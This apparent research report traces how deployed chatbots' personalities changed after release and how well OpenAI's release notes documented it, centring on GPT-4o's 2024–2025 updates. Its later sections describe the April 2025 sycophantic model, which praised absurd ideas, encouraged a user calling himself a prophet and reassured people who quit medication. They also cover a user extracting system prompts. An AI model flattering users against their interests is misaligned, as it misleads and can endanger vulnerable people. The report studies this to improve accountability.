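# Unannounced personality changes in deployed chat models, and how well their documentation kept up

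## How can a chatbot's personality change after release, and which documents should record it?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI added a new model, GPT-5, to ChatGPT, with a default style it described as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". On 15 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company made that default "warmer and more familiar" because users had found it too reserved. It kept the name GPT-5 for the changed version.

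A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. Here, a model's personality means the stable style of its replies, such as how warm and long they are, how much they flatter and how readily they disagree. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Developers adjust this style repeatedly while a model is in use, often without renaming the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to an earlier model, GPT-4o, in about a year, all "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness".

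Some of these changes are matters of taste, but others affect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. By September 2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that people were asking it deeply personal questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage has reason to want to know if it recently became more agreeable.

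### Where in the system a change can happen

Chatbot users interact with both a model and the software around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what developers disclose after release, sorts the possible changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The system layer includes the instructions, filters and switching rules around the model, and the limit on how much computation it can use for an answer. At the surface layer, the same model can behave differently in a chat app and in the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to call it.

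Developers usually change a model's weights through further post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text and shapes most of a model's personality. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes the model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model respond to prompts, rates the responses against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative importance determines the resulting personality, so a developer can change it unintentionally. An update also combines many small adjustments that OpenAI tests separately, and the combined update can behave differently from the individual adjustments. This was OpenAI's early explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A milder change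 appears in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 29 January 2025, which list more emoji for GPT-4o after more recent knowledge and better mathematics.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, is quicker to change because the model doesn't need retraining. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, its quick-answering model at the time, to make the default personality "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to context.

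Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen messages or replies and can block them. Microsoft's cloud service Azure applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI's own API does not, so Abraham and Bucknall treat the same underlying GPT-5 models as behaving differently on the two services. Filters affect personality indirectly, since a user whose message is blocked will probably think the chatbot is prim, whatever the model itself would have written.

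Memory changes a chatbot's manner for one user at a time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then put personal-advice questions to five models, with and without what the chatbot had gathered about each student, and had another model judge whether the replies found any fault with the user. Adding a condensed memory profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Still, a developer that changes what its chatbot remembers may change how it flatters users. On 15 October 2025 OpenAI began to roll out automatic management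 of saved memories, which keeps some details about a user prominent and moves others into the background.

Routing is the automatic choice of which model answers a message. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT as a system that routes between models, and OpenAI soon used routing for emotional conversations too. From 3 October 2025, OpenAI sent chats with signs of acute distress to a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had just retrained for them, even if the user had picked another non-reasoning model. Someone who preferred the older GPT-4o for its manner could therefore get a different manner when upset. ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

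The last setting is reasoning time, or how long a model works on a problem before it replies. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened it for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster answers, and accidentally shortened it for a third. It is unknown whether this changed the model's candour, but there is some reason to think it could. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six models adopted a user's hint, by asking the same questions neutrally and with a hint such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a wrong answer. On questions it had answered correctly without a hint, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% when it reasoned first. Most of the models also gave in less often when they reasoned, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to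 17%. The experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, on models that were already old in 2026, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of shortening reasoning time. In some cases the reasoning also hid the sycophancy, with the model using faulty arithmetic or a one-sided argument to reach the answer the user wanted.

OpenAI did not specify, in its August 2025 entry, which of these things it had altered to make GPT-5 warmer.

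### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point at one snapshot today and another next month. The name "GPT-5" in the ChatGPT menu is less specific than either. Abraham and Bucknall call it a family identifier, the name of a product line.

Aliases are convenient because software that calls one gets each new version without anyone rewriting the code, but the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called one alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, "risky to build software against" because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI has changed both the model behind its successor, chat-latest, and the description of what that alias stands for. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page described it as the Instant model then used in ChatGPT, with a snapshot that OpenAI would update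 regularly. By 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers described the alias instead as pointing to the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October OpenAI added business customers to that description.

A snapshot keeps a model's weights unchanged, but the chatbot's personality can still change if the company alters a filter or system prompt.

The chat product and the API often run different versions, partly because their customers want different things. A company that has tested its software against one snapshot wants to keep that snapshot, while the chat app gets whatever version the developer currently thinks is best. OpenAI advises developers to use its GPT-6.2 models for finished products and chat-latest to try out recent chat improvements. Updates and retirements can also reach the chat product and the API at different times. When OpenAI updated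 GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, ChatGPT and the alias received the new version immediately, and OpenAI promised developers a dated version "in the coming weeks". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API for the time being.

A model with the same weights can run under different instructions in an app and through the API. Claude's apps begin each conversation with a system prompt, and changes to that prompt do not affect the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. Anthropic publishes the prompt, but for current models it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Outside researchers who test a model through the API are therefore testing something close to the chatbot that the public uses, but they cannot easily establish how close.

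### What each document is for

The model card is the oldest of the relevant documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, its measured performance for different groups of people, and its limits. The card would also include the model's development date, its version, and how that version differs from earlier ones, which is directly relevant to personality updates. Readers could then check whether they had the latest version and match known faults to the right one.

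"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two worked examples, one of which is a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. The paper concludes from this that developers should update the model card with each new release. The proposal was written for classifiers that came out in numbered versions, so it had no need to consider a product whose instructions can change overnight under the same version number. The paper also acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it.

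A system card serves the same purpose for a model together with the safeguards around it, but is far longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages. Measurements of sycophancy or emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot) naturally belong there. But OpenAI said in May 2025 that it described its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", and a change to an existing model's personality seldom counts as one. A developer can instead publish new test results in an addendum, a later document that extends or updates an existing system card, without rewriting the whole card.

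Release notes are short, dated entries for users. They are the quickest of these documents to write and the place where ordinary users are most likely to learn of a change, if they find the right list. OpenAI keeps one list for ChatGPT as a product and another for its models. The 15 August 2025 update that made GPT-5 warmer appears in the product list but not in the model list.

A changelog serves software developers in the same way. Most entries in OpenAI's changelog cover prices, new features and limits, and the company reports changes in behaviour inconsistently. On 25 September 2026 it reported that it had fixed a fault in how two GPT-6 models handled images, and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their tests. On 24 November it recorded a new snapshot behind chat-latest but did not describe how the model's behaviour had changed. Anthropic also splits its records by audience.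 Its *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and its tools, and refer readers elsewhere for the Claude apps.

Behaviour specifications are a different sort of document because they record how a company wants its model to behave, which readers can mistake for how it does behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out "intended model behavior". On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance. Testing is needed to establish whether the model in ChatGPT complied that day, or had already complied for a month. Intended and actual behaviour can differ widely. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, and the company conceded afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

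### Silent updates, light announcements and documentation lag

Abraham and Bucknall give two definitions of a silent update. In their main text, it is a change to a deployed system that "materially affects user-facing behavior" without corresponding public disclosure. In their working definition, used for scoring, it is a change in behaviour or in the system without disclosure that links it to "a specific named version and effective date". The second definition is stricter about the notice but doesn't require the change to be material. The two can be combined to define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially alters its behaviour without a public notice tying the change to a named version and a date.

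When deciding whether a personality change was silent, it is more useful to accept the version name that users see than to require a dated snapshot. No developer in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running, so requiring one would make every chatbot personality change silent, and the term would no longer distinguish between changes. If the version name is enough, the August 2025 change to GPT-5 was not silent. OpenAI named the model, dated the entry, gave examples of the new phrasing ("Good question," "Great start") and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

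Many notices meet the test but tell users little. On 5 November 2024, OpenAI's whole entry for GPT-4o mini was one sentence saying that it had updated the model and for which users. A change like this is lightly announced, meaning that there is a notice but it is too vague to tell users what would behave differently. Distinguishing these changes from ones with no notice matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A company that publishes nothing needs a reason to publish, whereas one that publishes "improvements" needs a way to describe a model's manner, which is harder than it sounds. OpenAI's entry of 16 March 2026 for GPT-5.3 Instant was specific enough for any user to check, because it quoted teasing phrases that the update was meant to reduce, such as "You'll never believe…".

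A company can also disclose a change weeks after making it. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 but did not disclose this until 4 February, in the same entry where it announced that it had restored the setting it had shortened by accident. For those 25 days, subscribers who suspected that the model was thinking less could not confirm it from the model notes.

Documentation lag measures such delays as the time between a version's deployment and the first public document that reports how that version behaves. A statement of intended behaviour does not end the lag, and neither does an entry that only records that an update took place. The February 2026 entry is a hard case because OpenAI disclosed the new settings in it but not how they affected the answers. A release note that plainly describes the new manner ends the lag, perhaps on the first day, even if test results appear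 in an addendum months later or are never published. A lag figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which document ended it.

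## What did OpenAI tell users as GPT-4o changed between August 2024 and March 2025?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o as its flagship model on 13 May 2024. Between August 2024 and March 2025, it posted five notes about updates to that model and one about GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that people could switch to when they ran out of GPT-4o messages. All six are in OpenAI's list of model notes, but only the last is also in its general list for ChatGPT.

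| Date of entry | What OpenAI said about manner | What it said about abilities | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users "tend to prefer" the new version | Nothing specific | How the replies differed, and the day the model went live |
| 3 September 2024 | Nothing | Better use of uploaded files, better updating of memory | Whether tone or style had changed |
| 5 November 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | Nothing | Nothing | Everything except the date, the model and who would get it |
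| 20 November 2024 | Writing is "more natural, audience-aware" and more readable | Better with uploaded files, more thorough | Whether ordinary conversation had changed too, and when free users would get the update |
| 29 January 2025 | "A bit more enthusiastic" with emoji | Knowledge up to June 2024; better at images, mathematics, science and code | Any other change of style |
| 27 March 2025 | "More intuitive, creative, and collaborative"; slightly more concise, with fewer emoji and less layered formatting | Better at detailed instructions, code and classification | That free users would wait weeks for it |

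OpenAI did not report in any of these entries how often the model flattered people or gave in to them. But the entries became more informative over time, and in the first one the company argued that it could not yet do better.

### The August 2024 update

On Monday 12 August, OpenAI announced through the official ChatGPT account on X that there was "a new GPT-4o model out in ChatGPT since last week" and said it hoped people were enjoying it. "Last week" was 5 to 11 August, when OpenAI also published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), so people had been talking to the new model for between one and seven days before OpenAI mentioned it. The release note came later, according to VentureBeat, and did not describe how the new version behaved.

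Before OpenAI confirmed the update, the journalist Ryan Morrison wrote in Tom's Guide's *Did OpenAI just give ChatGPT a secret upgrade?* (2024) that ChatGPT felt faster and more creative than it had two weeks earlier, and that it now printed whole blocks of code instead of cutting them short. Morrison admitted to relying only on personal experience. The article suggested that ChatGPT had probably received gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot that OpenAI had just released to developers, but it was running a different model. After OpenAI confirmed the update, Morrison added in Tom's Guide's *I called it!* (2024) that the new model refused requests less often. That would be a real change of manner, and OpenAI's note doesn't mention it, but the evidence is weak because Morrison had no controlled comparison with the old version.

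Some users on X thought the model had learned to reason step by step, and VentureBeat put this in a headline. It corrected the article on 13 August, after OpenAI told it that there was no new reasoning process and that a user's own prompt could produce such answers. Other users believed OpenAI had switched on GPT-4o's built-in image generation, or that the new version was "Strawberry", the codename of a more powerful model rumoured at the time. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) quoted one user who, for the first time in a long while, had got better "vibes" from GPT-4o than from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VentureBeat also found people who thought the change was superficial.

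### Can a developer describe a change of manner?

OpenAI's note began with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", a stock phrase from app updates that the company put in quotation marks. OpenAI said experiments and qualitative feedback indicated that users tended to prefer the new model. It wanted to tell them exactly how the replies differed, but said that "figuring out how to granularly benchmark and communicate model behavior improvements" was still a research problem. Nine days earlier, Willison (2024) had quoted a similar explanation from Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders wrote that training these models "can be more discovery than invention", and that OpenAI had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differed but did not want to "give false confidence with a shallow story".

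This is a serious argument. If 55% of users preferred the new version's answers in a blind comparison, that figure wouldn't show whether the answers were more accurate, tidier, longer or more flattering. OpenAI could therefore know that people liked an update without knowing why. The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest GPT4o model is probably a bit better* was sympathetic, pointing out that such improvements are often subtle and that news of even a small one sets off speculation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update* (2024) was more critical of the vague note, but agreed that usefulness is hard to quantify because it depends on people's perceptions.

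Still, the argument justifies only some of what OpenAI used it to excuse. It explains the missing measurements and the lack of a complete list of changes, but not the delay, since OpenAI needed no benchmark to announce a new model on the day it went live. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld its qualitative feedback. That feedback presumably included remarks on how the new replies differed from the old ones, and OpenAI could have published some of them with a warning that they were incomplete. It could also have published old and new answers to a few questions for readers to compare. Such examples can be unrepresentative, but readers are less likely to misread them than a promise of "improvements".

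OpenAI later did something like this, giving users useful information without having solved its research problem. In the March 2025 entry, it reported what "early testers" had noticed and said it was curious whether users would agree. When it announced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it still thought that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", but it told users to expect fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

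Some changes are also much harder to detect than others. A tester will notice more emoji in ordinary replies within an afternoon. A greater willingness to agree with a mistaken user appears only when the user is mistaken, and even then a single agreeable reply proves little. Detecting it requires designing a test, running it on both versions and comparing the rates. Sanders's worry about false confidence applies here, because a user who reads that a model has become "more natural" may assume that its candour is unchanged. In August 2024 the difficulty of measuring sycophancy was a fair reason to leave it out of a short release note, but also a reason to build the test before the next update.

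### What the alias let outsiders test

With the August update, OpenAI let developers use ChatGPT's new model through the API under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. Its developer account announced this on X, and its changelog recorded the alias on 15 August. When a developer, Aidan McLau, asked why the company was running two different GPT-4os, Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the alias would track the model in ChatGPT and suited conversation, while the dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, was better for tasks such as calling functions in other software.

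Testing only the dated snapshot could therefore miss a change in ChatGPT. Through the alias, outsiders could send ChatGPT's own model the same question hundreds of times or compare it with competitors. Neowin's *OpenAI's new chatgpt-4o-latest model* (2024) reported that the model soon ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes were independent evidence that people liked the update, but like OpenAI's own evidence, they did not show what people liked about it.

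The chatgpt-4o-latest alias was a poor tool for studying change over time. *LLM 0.22, the annotated release notes* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had confirmed that they did not alter the company's other models without changing the dated name. The alias was the one exception, and it seemed to have no release notes. Anyone who wanted to compare two versions had to test the old one before it disappeared, without knowing when that would be. The alias also lacked some of the app's features. A developer complained in a forum thread, *chatgpt-4o-latest broken with responses API*, that it could not call tools, although GPT-4o in ChatGPT could. Input cost $5 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), twice the price of ordinary GPT-4o.

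Dated versions would have solved the comparison problem. OpenAI released one, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, on the day of ChatGPT's November update. The two models were presumably the same or close, though OpenAI didn't confirm this in the changelog. In March 2025 it promised another, and a reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* included the start of its name, "gpt-4o-2025". The changelog lists no such chat model, so OpenAI seems never to have released it. Without it, outsiders have no fixed copy of GPT-4o from early 2025 on which to run tests that nobody thought of at the time.

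### From September to February

It is unclear whether many users noticed the updates of 3 September and 5 November. The September entry is about files and memory, although memory can affect how much a chatbot flatters someone.

For the November update to GPT-4o, OpenAI posted on X that the model's creative writing had "leveled up" and was now more "engaging". Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just improved its creative writing chops* (2024) repeated this as something users could "reportedly expect". The release note used "audience-aware" instead of "engaging". Both wordings are more praise than description, and a user comparing an old reply with a new one could not have used them to tell which was which.

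The entry of 29 January 2025 is far more precise, but mostly about abilities. OpenAI said that the model's knowledge cutoff had moved from November 2023 to June 2024 and named the academic benchmarks on which it had improved. Some users noticed changes beyond the extra emoji. In a later thread about the March update on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that the January version had been bad at following instructions and catching nuance, and that the "subtle, careful, and accurate" GPT-4o of 2024 was gone. An undated complaint on the same forum, *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?*, may also concern the January version. The writer was using ChatGPT for fiction and found that it now overused italics, bold and capitals and broke the prose into fragments. It apologised when the writer objected, but kept writing the same way.

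Two forum posts are too few to show how common this was. But in its next note, in March, OpenAI promised less layered formatting and fewer emoji, which suggests it also thought the replies had become cluttered.

OpenAI then released an update without a note. On Saturday 15 February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X: "We put out an update to ChatGPT (4o). It is pretty good." According to BGR's *Is ChatGPT 'the best search product on the web'* (2025), the head of Perplexity, a rival company, asked what the update was about, and Altman replied that ChatGPT was now the best search product on the web. Users talked instead about the model's manner. Altman reposted one who found it "way more human-like" and better at following a style guide. Two days later, Willison called the model behind the alias "very chatty and keen on using emoji" and said it had been upgraded the week before.

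This update has no entry in either of OpenAI's lists of release notes or in its changelog. There may have been no separate February version, and the January one may only then have been reaching more people or the alias. The emoji fit that reading, and so does the Arena, where the March version's predecessor was dated 29 January. If so, OpenAI had documented the model but not when people would get it. If there was a new version, the update was very nearly silent, since the only notice was a post by the chief executive and OpenAI did not explain what had changed.

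### The March 2025 update and its two announcements

OpenAI first announced the 27 March update in a post on X, saying that the model handled detailed instructions and complex technical problems better, had "improved intuition and creativity", and used fewer emoji. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) called this a "somewhat frustrating" way to announce what sounded like a significant upgrade, with release notes "limited to a single tweet". Willison thought the announcement belonged in the developer changelog, which OpenAI had last updated on 20 March.

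OpenAI published the fuller note soon afterwards, probably on 27 March itself, because Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) quotes it at length and describes the announcement as made "today". The note was certainly out by 29 March, when a thread summarising it on OpenAI's forum had reached its eighth post. Willison's complaint was therefore accurate about the order, but it was out of date within two days at most, and probably within hours. The complaint about the changelog still holds, because the changelog has no entry for the March update.

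Of the six notes, this one describes the model's manner best, but it doesn't mention that the release was staggered. Neowin and The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more* both reported that paying users got the new model immediately and free users would get it over the next few weeks. For a while, then, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant one model for subscribers and another for everyone else, and a free user who read the note on 27 March would have looked for changes that had not arrived.

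The early posts in the forum thread, from 29 March or before, are mostly positive, and one user wrote that OpenAI had "done something special this time". The complaints come later and have no clear dates, so they are harder to tie to this update. One person who had been writing a story with ChatGPT found that "next day everything was changed" and asked to go back to the way it had been the day before. Another user offered to help work out what was different, but also wondered whether the writer had changed instead. The writer couldn't check, because ChatGPT didn't show which version had produced the earlier chapters.

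TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4o just got better, although I'm yet to notice a difference* (2025) reported no clear improvement on a few simple prompts. On the Arena, the new version scored 30 points more than the January one and moved from fourteenth to first in mathematics. A 30-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons, ignoring ties. A casual tester could see no difference while a novelist saw a large one, because an average over many voters can hide a large change in one kind of conversation. A month later, after the update of 25 April, Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. He may have meant the March update as well, though nothing in OpenAI's March note suggests such a problem.

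### Which were the five major updates?

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, but it did not list them. Excluding GPT-4o mini, there are five entries up to March. These match OpenAI's count only if the September entry, on files and memory, counts as a major update to helpfulness and the 25 April update is left out.

The five updates could instead include April's, which OpenAI released and then withdrew, and leave out September's, which had the least to do with personality. This seems slightly more natural, since the sentence about the five updates appears in an explanation of how the April one went wrong. The unlisted February update could also replace one of the others, if it was a separate version. Another candidate is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to work with canvas, its editing window, and announced on 3 October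 2024 as a "creative partner". No public evidence shows which list is correct, and OpenAI made more than five changes in any case. In August 2024 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company was "often making small improvements" to its models.

The August, November, January and March updates belong on either of the two main lists. If OpenAI's later description is right, all four were substantially about personality and helpfulness, but users could hardly have learned that from the notes. OpenAI declined to describe the change in August, mentioned the model's writing in November, and in January brought up emoji only after three paragraphs on knowledge, images and science. It didn't give users a reasonable idea of how the model would talk to them until March.

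## What went wrong with the April 2025 ChatGPT update, and who noticed first?

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. It praised people for almost anything they wrote, and users' complaints led OpenAI to begin withdrawing it the following Monday. Before the release, a team inside OpenAI had objected to the new model's manner, and people outside the company had already spent weeks complaining that the previous version flattered them.

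### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. On Friday Altman announced it on X: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality" (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). OpenAI also added an entry to its model notes, dated the same day. The entry covered memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics before mentioning "subtle changes to the way it responds", which OpenAI said made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

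Over the weekend, users posted examples of obvious flattery from ChatGPT. When one person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user proposed selling, literally, "shit on a stick", and the model called the plan "absolutely brilliant" in a reply that Willison (2025) reprinted. Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that it had reassured people who said they had stopped taking their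 medication.

The screenshots don't show how often the model behaved like this, because people share the most ridiculous replies they get, and some were trying to provoke them. But OpenAI came to agree with its users about what was wrong, and its description was more worrying than most of theirs. On 2 May OpenAI said that the update had also led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions, none of which users could have guessed from the release note.

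OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring the model and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Altman had conceded part of it on Friday, when a user told him that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately" and he agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which first appeared on Saturday, quotes him admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering heavily. The user's word "lately" suggests that the complaint was partly about the previous version.

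Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the older version back by Tuesday, and Altman said paying users would have it later that day.

OpenAI announced the update with little detail, in a dated release-notes entry that named the model. The release notes did not plainly describe the new version's manner until 29 April, when OpenAI wrote that it had reverted the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". Leaving aside Altman's posts on X, the documentation came about four days after the rollout ended, when the version was almost gone.

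### OpenAI's changing explanation

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave the first explanation the day after the Sunday patch, writing that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had copies of the system prompt from before and after. A user known for getting chatbots to reveal their instructions had both. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

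This looked like the answer, and on 30 April Willison decided to believe it until OpenAI denied it. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was only a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model. Willison wished OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic did, so that people would not need to use tricks to extract them. A public, dated copy would have shown immediately whether the suspicious line was new.

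On 29 April OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first official account of what went wrong. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer a choice of default personalities. In the post, OpenAI did not explain how the model had passed its review or say whether the release notes had been good enough.

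Willison called this post "relatively thin", but found it notable that OpenAI had discussed the problem on its news site at all. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user asked when people would understand the "day-to-day difference in the model" and added, "A twitter post is not sufficient."

OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, was much fuller and described the training, the tests, the decision to release and the communication errors. Willison (2025) was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

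### How separate improvements added up to flattery

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. It gave the most detail about a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

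OpenAI uses multiple reward signals in reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training. One primary signal had been limiting sycophancy, and OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its influence.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen when each change seems harmless. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose two training changes each reduce that weight by seven percentage points. With either change alone, the weight is 73% and the candid reply still scores higher, by about 0.72 to 0.68. With both, the weight is 66% and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.702 to 0.698. Training repeats such comparisons many times,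 so even a small advantage can change a model's manner if it is consistent.

OpenAI has not published the real proportions. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) tried to reconstruct more of the process from OpenAI's description. He thought the company had probably trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then rewarded GPT-4o for replies predicted to get a thumbs-up. If so, GPT-4o could learn to raise the predicted approval without becoming more useful. Lambert called this over-optimisation and argued that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning improves whichever is easiest to improve.

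Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just shared a poem, for example, is likely to rate praise for it more highly than a stranger would. OpenAI similarly said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

It is less clear how new this use of feedback was. On 29 April OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it said the update had "introduced" a reward based on that data. OpenAI may have used the data differently before. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be its first use as a reward, since the company had collected the clicks for a couple of years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams also blamed the heavy weight given to conversations that users had liked. That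 supports the general explanation, but OpenAI did not publish a test separating the effect of this signal from the effects of memory and the newer data.

### Why the review did not stop it

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, which by then was an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

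OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before users see a model, also looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to echo the user, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, not ordinary ones such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that, ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before deployment. A test for mass manipulation would probably have missed the sycophancy anyway, because it would have looked for something closer to propaganda.

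The missing sycophancy test is hard to excuse. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. In February 2025, members of OpenAI's model-behaviour team had told The Verge that getting rid of it was a priority, according to Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025).

The A/B tests could not make up for this because they had much the same bias as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning approval, and it lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the things it measures in such tests. A version that had learned to flatter would therefore be expected to do well.

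Before each release, OpenAI has people talk to the model in what it calls "vibe checks". OpenAI said on 2 May that some of these testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy. Some were more concerned about its tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

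Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal test result. Even then, OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees remember. Most importantly, the company admits that it knew of the testers' doubts and made "the wrong call" by releasing the model because users in the trial had liked it.

The employees' account also makes the release note look worse. OpenAI told users that the model was "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations, but its team had complained that the model was too eager to keep conversations going. Both may well describe the same behaviour, in which case OpenAI advertised as an improvement what its specialists had considered a fault. Nothing in the note corresponded to the team's other objection, which was to the extravagant praise.

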